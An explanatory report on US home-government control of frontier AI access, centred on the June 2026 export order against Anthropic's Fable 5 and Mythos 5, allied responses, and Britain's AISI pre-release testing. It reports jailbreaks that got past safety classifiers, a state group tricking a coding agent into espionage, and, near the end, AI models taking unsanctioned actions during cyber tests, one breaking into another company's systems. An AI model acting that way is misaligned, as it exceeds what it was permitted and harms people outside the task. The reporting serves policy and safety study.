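# Home-government control of frontier AI labs and the AI safety strategies of allied countries

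## Who controls frontier models and what allied governments can do about it

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies in the United States and China build nearly all of them. A company's home government, meaning the government with legal authority over it, can decide who abroad may use the company's models. A dependent state is a country that uses frontier models but hosts no company that builds them. Most US allies are dependent states. The US government used this power on 12 June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered the San Francisco developer Anthropic to keep two of its Claude models from foreign nationals, and the company switched both off worldwide.

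Allied governments have two goals, supply and safety. They want assurance that the models their hospitals, banks and ministries use will remain available, and they want some say over how developers build and test models that could behave in unintended ways or help an attacker break into a power grid. A policy that serves one goal may do nothing for the other.

### How a model reaches its users

A trained model consists mainly of billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which need software to run them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run and modify a copy. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights on its own servers or a cloud company's, and customers use the model through a website or an API, which lets one program call another. They send prompts over the internet and get answers back but, as Harvard Law Review's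 *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out, never see the weights, architecture or source code.

When a model runs on the developer's servers, every answer depends on the developer agreeing to produce it. The developer can end access by refusing further requests, leaving the customer with only the answers it already has. By contrast, a chip already delivered to a Tokyo data centre keeps working until it wears out, even if its owner can never buy another. A downloaded model also keeps working, though it falls behind newer ones, because an order to the developer does not affect the copy. Governments therefore consider a fallback, a weaker or older model they can keep running through a cut-off.

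Ordinary contingency plans cover a supplier that goes bankrupt or suffers an outage, but they work badly when the law forbids a solvent, working supplier to serve its customers. *Sovereign by necessity* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) notes that customers then usually have no contractual remedy and that the supplier cannot fix the problem. A second American supplier is only a partial backup, since the same government can restrict it too. A developer also cannot easily limit a cut-off to the people the government is targeting. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so an order aimed at foreigners also cut off Americans.

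### Where the computing power and the models are

The figure most often quoted for concentration is 90%. It appears in CNAS's *The Rise of Sovereign AI*, an index of government-backed AI projects that the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, published in April 2026 and updated in August. According to CNAS, the United States and China hold 90% of the computing power needed to develop and run frontier AI. The number is older than the index. CNAS took it from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware and estimated that in May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance and China 15%. (GPUs are the processors on which most AI runs.)

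A newer estimate, from Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* in October 2026, is lower at 82%. It puts 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China, counting chips China makes itself. One estimate is based on known clusters and the other on customs and production records, so the gap between them is not evidence that computing power has spread. The Chinese share is also hard to measure because many of the chips are smuggled, roughly a third of China's total through 2025 by Epoch AI's median estimate.

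Control of computing power depends on who owns it as well as where it is. Epoch AI found that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. A data centre that one of these companies runs in Frankfurt is under German law, but the company is also subject to US law.

One claim in circulation is that all fifty top-ranked models come from the two countries. CNAS now says "virtually all", citing LMArena, a public leaderboard where users vote for the answers they prefer. This ranking is a fair guide to which models people like to use, but a poor guide to which are most dangerous. The ranking does not change the overall picture much.

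The United States depends on a Taiwanese company, TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. For finished frontier models, though, other countries depend mostly on the United States.

In AI policy, a middle power is usually an economically or diplomatically influential country other than the United States and China. Scholars of international relations have never agreed whether military strength, regional influence, diplomatic conduct or self-description makes a country a middle power. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo et al., 2026) defines one as a jurisdiction that hosts no frontier developer but has a market, regional standing or body of rules that developers must take into account. It does not define the group by wealth because that would leave out Kenya and Nigeria, which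 are drafting some of the most demanding rules for AI providers. France and Canada are hard to classify under the study's definition because Mistral and Cohere train general-purpose models there, though with less computing power than its frontier threshold.

### The home government's levers

The US government has five main ways to control who gets frontier AI, and they differ considerably in speed and legal basis.

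Export licences are the most formal means of control. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can require a single company to get a licence to export a named item by sending it an "is-informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. The Bureau had used such letters on Nvidia's chip sales to China before it sent one about a model, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). It is unsettled whether this power covers a foreigner using a model through a chat window. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, cites advisory opinions going back to 2009 in which the Bureau treated cloud services as outside its authority. The bill would extend that authority to remote access, and in late July 2026 it was still moving through Congress, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote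 Possibility* (2026).

A newer form of control is review before release. On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which set up a framework for federal agencies to examine the most advanced models for up to 30 days before launch. Developers take part voluntarily, and the legal forum Just Security argued that the president could not have made the review compulsory without a statute. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* calls the scheme voluntary "in name only". The latter view seems closer to practice, because ten days after the order was signed, developers saw what the Commerce Department could do to a company by letter. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August but had still not published it by mid-October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) surveyed it, so outsiders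 could not check its terms. Conner could not establish, for example, whether it stops developers from sharing models with foreign governments.

The US government sometimes restricts access to frontier models by asking developers to limit it. OpenAI limited the launch of its GPT-5.6 Sol model in June at the administration's request, as O'Brien (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers*. Washington also asked American developers not to give Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests models, access to new models before release. It had reversed that request by October, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Such requests involve no licence decision that anyone could appeal, and an allied government may learn of one only when a developer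 stops responding.

The administration's control has extended to individual customers. At first, only customers it had approved could use GPT-5.6 Sol. In July, CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026) reported that officials were choosing which companies got the newest models, a choice that Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made themselves. A White House official denied that the White House approves releases. By September there was a "trusted partner" programme for early access, and The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House's AI Whitelist* described companies competing to join it without knowing the criteria.

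Export restrictions on chips are the slowest and oldest of these controls, and the United States has used them against China since October 2022. They limit what a country can build next but don't affect the machines it already has. The Commerce Department tightened them again on 16 November 2026. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) describes a 132-page rule that restricts sales to data centres in more than twenty countries under US arms embargoes. The rule also requires new licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, which are not US adversaries but where officials see a raised risk of diversion.

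*America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser 2026) argues that Washington has no standard way to assess a model's risks and no proportionate remedy when it finds them, so it falls back on emergency controls and private pressure. Woodward and Rogoyski warn that Beijing, the home government of Chinese labs, could also restrict their future models, including the open-weight ones that some countries now treat as a fallback in case Washington restricts access to American models.

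### Cutting off and watching

In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman gave the standard account of this kind of power, which they called "weaponized interdependence". Global networks tend to grow around a few hubs, and a state with authority over a hub can cut others off (the "chokepoint effect") and monitor what passes through (the "panopticon effect"). They studied financial messaging between banks and the infrastructure of the internet.

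Woodward and Rogoyski apply the theory to AI, where the hub is a handful of products and the cloud systems that serve them. They interpret the June order as the closing of a chokepoint. The panopticon part of the theory also applies, at least in principle, because a foreign ministry that drafts cables with an American model sends its drafts to servers run by a company under US jurisdiction. This is an inference from how the service works, not evidence of what any agency collects.

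The theory also predicts that other countries will try to escape their dependence. Woodward and Rogoyski consider satellite navigation the closest precedent. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe, though a longstanding ally, paid for its own system, Galileo. By contrast, the United States restricted encryption exports in the 1990s but had largely given up by 2000, because the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software.

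Frontier AI partly resembles both encryption and satellite navigation. Open weights spread the way encryption did. But a country that wants its own frontier model faces a harder task than Galileo's builders did, because their target was fairly fixed, while the cost of training a leading model has multiplied by 2 to 3.5 each year. Coercion may well push allies to seek independence from foreign labs, but most will be able to afford only part of it.

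### Four responses, for supply and for safety

The June order shows why supply and safety need separate treatment. For a company in Lyon or Leeds, the order was a supply failure, but the officials who issued it saw it as a security measure, reportedly prompted by a way around the safeguards on one of the models. A firm promise of uninterrupted access to an ally would also make the US government hesitate before withdrawing a dangerous model, a drawback that few advocates of guaranteed access discuss at length.

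Building domestic models is the most direct response to a cut-off. It is a common form of sovereign AI, a loose term for national control over some of the chips, data centres, data, models or rules that a country's AI use depends on. According to CNAS's *Sovereign AI's Second Wave Is Coming Into View* (2026), fear of losing foreign suppliers is driving more governments to train models from scratch, and such models now make up about 40% of the model projects it counts. All of them lag far behind the frontier. About two-thirds have fewer than 70 billion parameters, while Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, has 2.8 trillion. They can still be useful, as when the Swiss canton of Ticino adapted the national model Apertus to translate confidential documents and it outperformed one of Meta's models. The safety benefit is that the government can inspect and regulate a domestic developer, but this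 does not change the American models that its citizens also use.

Open-weight models give a country a capable fallback far more cheaply. They also let its researchers study a model directly instead of through a company's interface. But nobody can recall a published model after finding a flaw in it, and users can remove its safeguards. Of the four responses, this one has the sharpest conflict between the two aims, because publishing the weights both protects supply and removes control.

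Evaluation capacity means the staff, tools, computing power and model access a government needs to test what a model can do and how it behaves. Its purpose is safety. It does not keep any service running, but a government can use it to judge which fallback is good enough for which job. Its weakness is that governments depend on the developer and, as Britain found, on the developer's home government for access to unreleased models. Testing also gives a government no authority by itself. Schwab and colleagues mapped twenty jurisdictions and found that almost every evaluation body in them lacks the power to act on its own findings. Outside the EU, none of the twenty jurisdictions legally requires developers to have their models evaluated.

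Agreements between governments could in theory both guarantee access and set common testing rules. So far supply has been easier to agree on. In November 2026 the United States and eight partners settled on a joint effort to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, according to a Financial Times report summarised in EconoTimes' *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (2026). The effort's reported scope does not include model safety. The policy writer Anton Leicht, whose argument Schwab and colleagues describe, doubts that safety treaties will follow, because Washington regards control over its own AI development as a strategic necessity. He thinks middle powers should concentrate on how people deploy models at home.

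### Chatham House's four strategies

*How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance*, published by the London think tank Chatham House in February 2026, sorts the options differently. It starts from the judgement that full independence is out of reach, even for the United States and China, and recommends four strategies.

| Strategy | What the country does | Example | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
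| Specialise | Makes itself indispensable in one part of the supply chain | The Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet machines for printing chips | Large early bets, and the risk of losing the prize to a foreign buyer, as Britain lost DeepMind to Google in 2014 |
| Align | Commits to the American or the Chinese camp in return for access | The United Arab Emirates, first foreign partner in the US Stargate data-centre project | Little room for manoeuvre if the patron's priorities change |
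| Share | Pools money, rules and bargaining power with other states | The European Union | Members must trust one another and keep to a common line |
| Hedge | Mixes foreign suppliers and builds its own systems only where it must | Japan and Singapore | Heavy technical demands, and suspicion from every supplier |

These strategies describe a country's relations with its suppliers, while the four responses (domestic models, open weights, evaluation and agreements) are things a government can pay for or sign. The two lists partly overlap. A country that hedges will probably use open weights and some domestic models, and countries that share may build models jointly and negotiate as a bloc. Specialising matches none of the four responses, and it is the only strategy that gives a middle power a chokepoint of its own.

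This scheme includes little about safety. Chatham House says an aligned country should keep the capacity to evaluate foreign systems in case the terms get worse, and it counts the EU's common AI rules as part of sharing. Otherwise, the strategies concern access and leverage. A government could succeed completely at any of them and still have no influence over how an American lab tests its next model.

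Having a strategy also does not exempt a country from these controls. Singapore, which Chatham House treats as a model of hedging, is on November's list of countries that need new chip licences. Chatham House described aligning with a superpower as a bet that it will remain "both willing and able to provide access". Four months later, the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic made no exception for allies.

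## The US export order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for every foreign user. A second letter, on 26 June, exempted a list of American institutions, and a third lifted the requirement on 30 June, after 18 days. According to Rozenshtein, the order was the first time a government had enforced export controls against access to an AI model, and not just against shipments of chips.

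### Access before the order

That spring, the White House had begun to influence who could use Anthropic's best models. In April the company unveiled Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding security flaws in software. Anthropic limited access to Project Glasswing, a group of about fifty companies and agencies that were to fix weaknesses in their own systems before attackers found them. The company soon proposed expanding the group to 120. The White House blocked the plan, citing national security and the supply of computing power, according to the think tank ORF Middle East.

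Germany's central bank publicly called for European access to Mythos, while the Swiss financial regulator FINMA warned that uncontrolled availability of such models would be a "systemic risk". Singaporean minister Tan Kiat How told parliament on 5 May that the government had no direct access and should not assume it would always get new models early. *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that only a few countries, including Britain, could run evaluations at first.

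Executive Order 14409, the voluntary review scheme that President Trump signed on 2 June, was weaker than an earlier draft. Trump was due to sign that draft on 21 May but rejected it hours beforehand, reportedly after his former AI adviser David Sacks raised concerns, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The signed order gave the Treasury and two security agencies 60 days to develop a classified test of models' cyber capabilities and decide which models the scheme would cover. It also expressly stated that it gave no authority to create a licensing requirement, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. Ten days after the signing, the Commerce Department used a different law to impose a licensing requirement on a single company.

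### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic launched Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of one underlying model, on Tuesday 9 June. Fable 5 went on general sale with strong safeguards, chiefly classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that watch a conversation and block requests that look like harmful cyber work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners. Before the launch, the US government, Britain's AISI and private testers had spent thousands of hours trying to get past Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), none of them found a "universal jailbreak", a method that unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviour.

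Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, then found a narrower one. The administration and Anthropic disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios that the government had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release (*Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI*, 2026). Sacks said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or pull the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a minor flaw.

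Anthropic received the letter at 5:21 pm Eastern Time on Friday 12 June. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required the company to get a licence before providing either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic switched off both models for all customers that night but kept its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, available.

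Americans lost access because the letter covered foreign persons even inside the United States. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have excluded a French engineer working in Seattle, for example. Many people also reach a model through their employer's software, which sends requests from staff in several countries through one company account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check even automated systems that might send a foreign employee's request to one of the models. To block only foreign persons, Anthropic would have had to know the nationality of its customers' employees as well as its own users. The order also covered Anthropic's foreign staff, who could have included people it needed to repair the safeguards.

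### The refused British exemption

The G7 leaders met at Evian-les-Bains in France a few days later. Keir Starmer, the British prime minister, asked for an exemption for British citizens and companies. According to Human Events' *Trump admin will not give G7 allies access* (2026), a US official told the New York Post that exempting another country would be "completely illogical", and the refusal also applied to the other G7 allies. The account relies on unnamed officials, but it is consistent with the exemptions of 26 June, which went to American institutions.

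The official's argument makes some sense for Fable 5. If the danger was that any member of the public could get past its safeguards, millions of British users posed no less risk than millions of users elsewhere. The argument is weaker for Mythos 5, which went only to selected partners. Ten days after Evian, the Commerce Department drew up a list of organisations it trusted with that model, so selective access was feasible. Britain's testers had also helped check Fable's safeguards before launch, but the country received no special treatment.

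Washington had some reason not to trust every organisation in an allied country. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reported that US officials were worried about Mythos reaching partners too closely linked to China, reportedly including a telecoms company from South Korea, a US treaty ally. But that concern supports vetting organisations individually, whereas the June letter treated a British hospital and a Chinese intelligence agency alike.

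### How the models came back

On 26 June Lutnick exempted more than 100 American companies and agencies from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. The exemption also covered their foreign employees and Anthropic's. He left the controls on Fable 5 in place and reserved the right to change the list of exempt organisations "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). For a few days, selected American companies could use Mythos 5, the less restricted model, while nobody could use Fable 5, the version built for the public.

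The letter of 30 June lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day. According to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026), Anthropic agreed in return to look for security risks and fix them, work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls if the company broke its commitments or circumstances changed.

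Anthropic had also trained a new classifier, which it said blocked, in over 99% of cases, the technique Amazon had reported. The classifier also raised more false alarms during ordinary programming work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds that the company promised US agencies earlier access to new models and their safeguards, computing power for government research, and prompt notice of serious jailbreaks. These are real gains for safety testing, but allied governments, whose citizens had lost the same service, received no equivalent promise. When Fable 5 returned, Anthropic was still negotiating with the US government over access to Mythos 5 for Glasswing's international partners.

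### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control "dual-use" items, meaning civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses, under detailed rules in the Export Administration Regulations. Sending a controlled item out of the United States in any manner is an export, and sending it on from one foreign country to another is a re-export. Sharing controlled technology with a foreign person inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's country. For example, if a company in Texas shows controlled technology to a Brazilian employee, that counts as an export to Brazil. US citizens and permanent residents do not count as foreign persons.

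Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two provisions that Lutnick relied on. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Act allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations allows the department to tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk of an item reaching military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that such is-informed letters usually concern particular foreign buyers. This one covered every foreigner in the world. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported capabilities gave some factual basis for fearing misuse by foreign intelligence services, but it found no precedent for basing a worldwide licence requirement on that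 fear.

The harder legal question is whether using a model counts as an export, since the weights stay on the server. When Lutnick sent his letter, the department's website still carried its advisory opinions exempting remote use of cloud software if no technology or source code was transferred. The House had also passed the Remote Access Security Act in January, which suggests its members thought existing law was inadequate.

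The government could defend the letter in two ways. It could argue that the model itself is controlled "technology", which the regulations define as information required to develop, produce or use some other item. Mayer Brown notes that the letter did not identify any such item. Or it could argue that some of the model's answers are controlled technology, for example if they help someone build tools for a cyberattack. Rozenshtein finds this arguable. But this argument would justify blocking those answers, and would justify a ban on all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters could not block them reliably, which was in dispute.

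No court had settled these questions when the order ended. A legal technology company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive, but Lutnick withdrew the directive within days of Mayer Brown's account of the case. The department can therefore still rely on the same interpretation of its powers if it issues another such letter.

### What the AI Diffusion rule would have missed

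The Biden administration had tried to control exports of AI models by a published rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, issued in January 2025. The rule covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 computational operations and sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies had preferential access, countries under US arms embargoes faced near-total restriction, and the rest faced caps on how much computing power they could import. Anthropic supported the framework in *Securing America's Compute Advantage*. Some allies in the middle tier objected. In May 2025, before the main obligations took effect, the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule and announced that it would rescind it.

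| | AI Diffusion rule, January 2025 | Letter to Anthropic, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| What it controlled | Weights of closed models above 10^26 training operations, and exports of chips | Two named models, including use over the internet |
| Treatment of allies | Preferential access for eighteen | None at first |
| Form | Published rule | Private letter |
| Timing | Main obligations due later | Immediate |
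| Outcome | Rescinded before they took effect | Lifted after 18 days |

The rule was more predictable than the letter, and a close ally would have known how it would be treated. But the rule would not have covered many of the models that now matter. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December 2026 that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Under the 2025 threshold, Anthropic could have sent the weights of those models abroad without a licence. Because Kaplan's statement doesn't cover every model, it doesn't show whether Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were below the threshold.

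A fixed threshold also becomes less useful as training methods improve. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimated that algorithmic efficiency rises about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that took 10^26 operations in January 2025 would take about 1.7 × 10^25 a year later and 2.8 × 10^24 by January 2027, so officials would have had to cut the threshold to about 3% of its original level to keep catching models of the same ability. The estimate is an average over many models, so the exact figure matters less than the downward trend.

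The rule also controlled the transfer of weights and not remote use, so people anywhere in the world could still have used a model trained with ten times the threshold. It was better suited to preventing a developer from placing a copy of its model in an insecure foreign data centre. It would not have addressed the risk the administration cited in June, that someone abroad might misuse the model through an ordinary account.

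### Was the order justified?

The security case for the order starts with what these models can do. Anthropic says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled human experts. According to Stanciuc, Mythos found weaknesses in classified US systems within hours during a government test. Foreign states have already misused Anthropic's products. Woodward and Rogoyski recount that in 2025 a Chinese state-sponsored group tricked the company's coding agent into doing an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work in a spying campaign against about thirty organisations. A public model that gave attackers Mythos-level help would be a serious problem, and defenders would need time to patch their systems before its release. The official who spoke to Axios on 12 June made the same argument, saying that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps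 for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences.

Sacks's description of the jailbreak as making a cyber weapon operable is stronger than the published evidence supports. Anthropic tested weaker models on the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report and found that several could identify them. In one case Fable 5 had also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including Kimi K2.7 from China. If these findings are correct, blocking Fable 5 took little capability away from attackers.

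Anthropic has an interest in this conclusion, and the government has published no evidence to check it against. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the decision followed from the government's own assessment of the risks. S&P Global (2026) reports that he said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's model-testing body. But Anthropic says CAISI researchers tested both the original and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. More than 120 security and technology professionals also signed an open letter asking the government to lift the order.

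A short delay to let defenders prepare can be a reasonable precaution even when the evidence is incomplete. The lack of published criteria is harder to defend, because developers cannot design a model to meet a standard they have not seen. On 18 June, two Democratic and two Republican members of the House sent Lutnick twelve questions, including what evidence he had used, whether other models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to regain access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). Anthropic argued that the standard implied by the order would halt every new frontier release, since no company can yet prevent all jailbreaks.

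Allied governments had no formal part in the decision. Kessler said that an is-informed letter does not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. So the procedure did not require anyone to consult even the State Department, which handles relations with allies. Allied governments had a stake in security as well as in continued service. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) points out that models like Mythos help cyber defenders around the world, and a cut-off takes this help away from a British power company as well as taking a tool from attackers.

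The order may also have made American models less attractive. William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls at the Commerce Department, argues in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that overly strict controls push buyers towards other suppliers, even inferior ones. He cites satellites, encryption and night-vision equipment as earlier cases. Chinese open-weight models are the obvious alternative, but they were already popular for their price, so their growth since June is poor evidence of how many customers the order drove away. Reinsch also sees a risk in weak controls, because widely sold technology eventually reaches China and Russia. His account implies that governments must choose between losing buyers and letting rivals get the technology. That is probably right, and it strengthens the case for telling allies in advance how the choice will be made.

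### Control after June

Government control over access also extended to OpenAI, which gave GPT-5.6 a restricted launch on 26 June, the day Lutnick exempted his list of American institutions. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said publicly that the process was not "optimal". The company called the limit a short-term step, but the approvals continued. In July, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that both Anthropic's Glasswing list and the partner list for OpenAI's similar Daybreak programme now needed government consent.

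Kessler's testimony helps explain why developers agreed. Asked how the government could compel the next company to come forward, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute, a Washington economics think tank, told Axios in *Anthropic export ban sounds alarms for AI industry* (2026) that foreign customers would now expect the US government to see security risks in future OpenAI and Google models too, and might lose access to them.

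Access to the most capable AI models had become an issue for NATO by the time its leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. European governments wanted the models for cyber defence, and Washington decided who got them. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued before the summit that allies could use every capability available to their adversaries if they moved first. Stanciuc expected the official programme to barely mention the subject. Unequal access is awkward for a defensive alliance because a weakness in a shared network can harm every member, even if only some have the tools to find it.

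Congress has started to consider writing the power to block models into law. In July, after an OpenAI model broke into another company's systems during testing, Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced an AI Kill Switch Act. Lieu, a Democrat, had signed the June letter questioning Lutnick's order, so he evidently objected to how the government had used its power, not to the power itself. By 4 December members had made three larger proposals, which Transformer compares in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models.

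The three proposals differ mainly in how much they require before anything goes wrong. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would make developers get approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and allow limits on how fast capabilities grow, though most of its measures would take 18 months to begin. None of the three is law. A statute could give allies a known procedure and some warning, which the June letter did not. It would also make permanent the home government's power to cut off allies' access.

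In early December 2026 the government reportedly tried to influence research as well as releases. *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research* (Digg, December 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked the two companies to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses their models had found. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (5 December) announced no pause. The companies said the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. They also said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to keep their models from helping to develop new attacks.

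Publishing a way to break a cipher before anyone has replaced it would help attackers everywhere, which is a good reason for secrecy. But allied banks and ministries rely on much of the same cryptography, and under the reported arrangement they would learn of a flaw only when the companies or the NSA chose to tell them. The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (December 2026), supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research, because nobody can assume that such discoveries will stay within one country or a few labs.

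## Britain's testing of American models before release

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the model's launch in June 2026. A few days later the US order cut off British users, and Washington refused Britain an exemption. Britain is unusually good at examining frontier models, but it has no independent company that builds them. Google DeepMind is based in London but is owned by an American company.

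### Why Britain chose testing

Testing suits a country in this position because it costs far less than training. Training a frontier model requires huge data centres, while testing one requires skilled staff, enough computing power to run the finished model many times, and permission to use it. The government learns what a model can do before criminals or hostile states get hold of it, and can warn banks and power companies to patch their systems. Expertise might also give Britain some influence over companies that it cannot easily regulate.

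The institute grew out of a government taskforce that started in 2023 with £100 million. It became the AI Safety Institute that November, around the time of the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, and was renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Updates on its website show how quickly it grew. By February 2024 it had recruited leaders from DeepMind and Oxford and had begun testing models before release. By May it had more than 30 technical researchers and had announced an office in San Francisco, close to the developers. In 2025 it had more than 100 technical staff and a budget of about £66 million a year. Bloomberg describes it as the world's best-funded government-backed AI body, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

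AISI worked closely with the US government from early on. In April 2024 it agreed with its American counterpart, now called CAISI, to test models jointly and share access to them. Later that year, the two bodies jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. They were still working together in July 2026, when they published a joint assessment of China's Kimi K3.

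AISI is a research organisation within a government department, not a regulator. No statute lets it demand a model, delay a launch or fine a developer, and the government has put off the AI legislation that might have changed this. Developers give it pre-release access voluntarily, and AISI calls its work with Anthropic and OpenAI "voluntary collaborations". It also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind and, since May 2026, a partnership with Microsoft.

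The companies have good reasons to cooperate. In February 2026 AISI's red team, which attacks systems to find their weaknesses, published an automated technique that produced universal jailbreaks against the best-defended models. Developers would much rather learn of such weaknesses from a government tester than from a criminal. The National Cyber Security Centre, the government's cyber defence agency, also helps AISI, and it knows more about real attacks than most companies do.

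Before a model's release, AISI may test a version with its safeguards switched off, to see what the model would do if someone got past them. It may also read the reasoning text that the model writes before it answers. AISI's April 2026 study *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research* simulated the inside of an AI company to test how a model would behave while helping with safety research.

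### From hacking puzzles to simulated attacks

AISI tests cyber skills partly with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a system and retrieve hidden data. Before April 2025, no model could complete the expert-level exercises. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

A real attack takes many steps in the right order, so AISI also built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the network requires 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in three of ten attempts, and it completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

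The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once somebody had given it access to the network. However, each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The model was still making progress when it reached that limit, so it would probably have done better with a higher one.

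In May AISI tested a newer version of the same model, which took over The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, according to *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026). With so few attempts, the rise from three to six could be luck. But the new version also completed Cooling Tower, a simulation focused on industrial systems that no model had finished before, in three of ten attempts. AISI's April finding about Cooling Tower was out of date within about a month, so long gaps in access would leave a body that needs permission to test each new version relying on outdated results.

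### A test that affected real people

AISI's testing has caused trouble. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it tested seven models on two simulated networks in 122 runs. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reported that investigators found 19 unsanctioned actions in ten of those runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine such runs among Mythos 5's 43, or about one in five.

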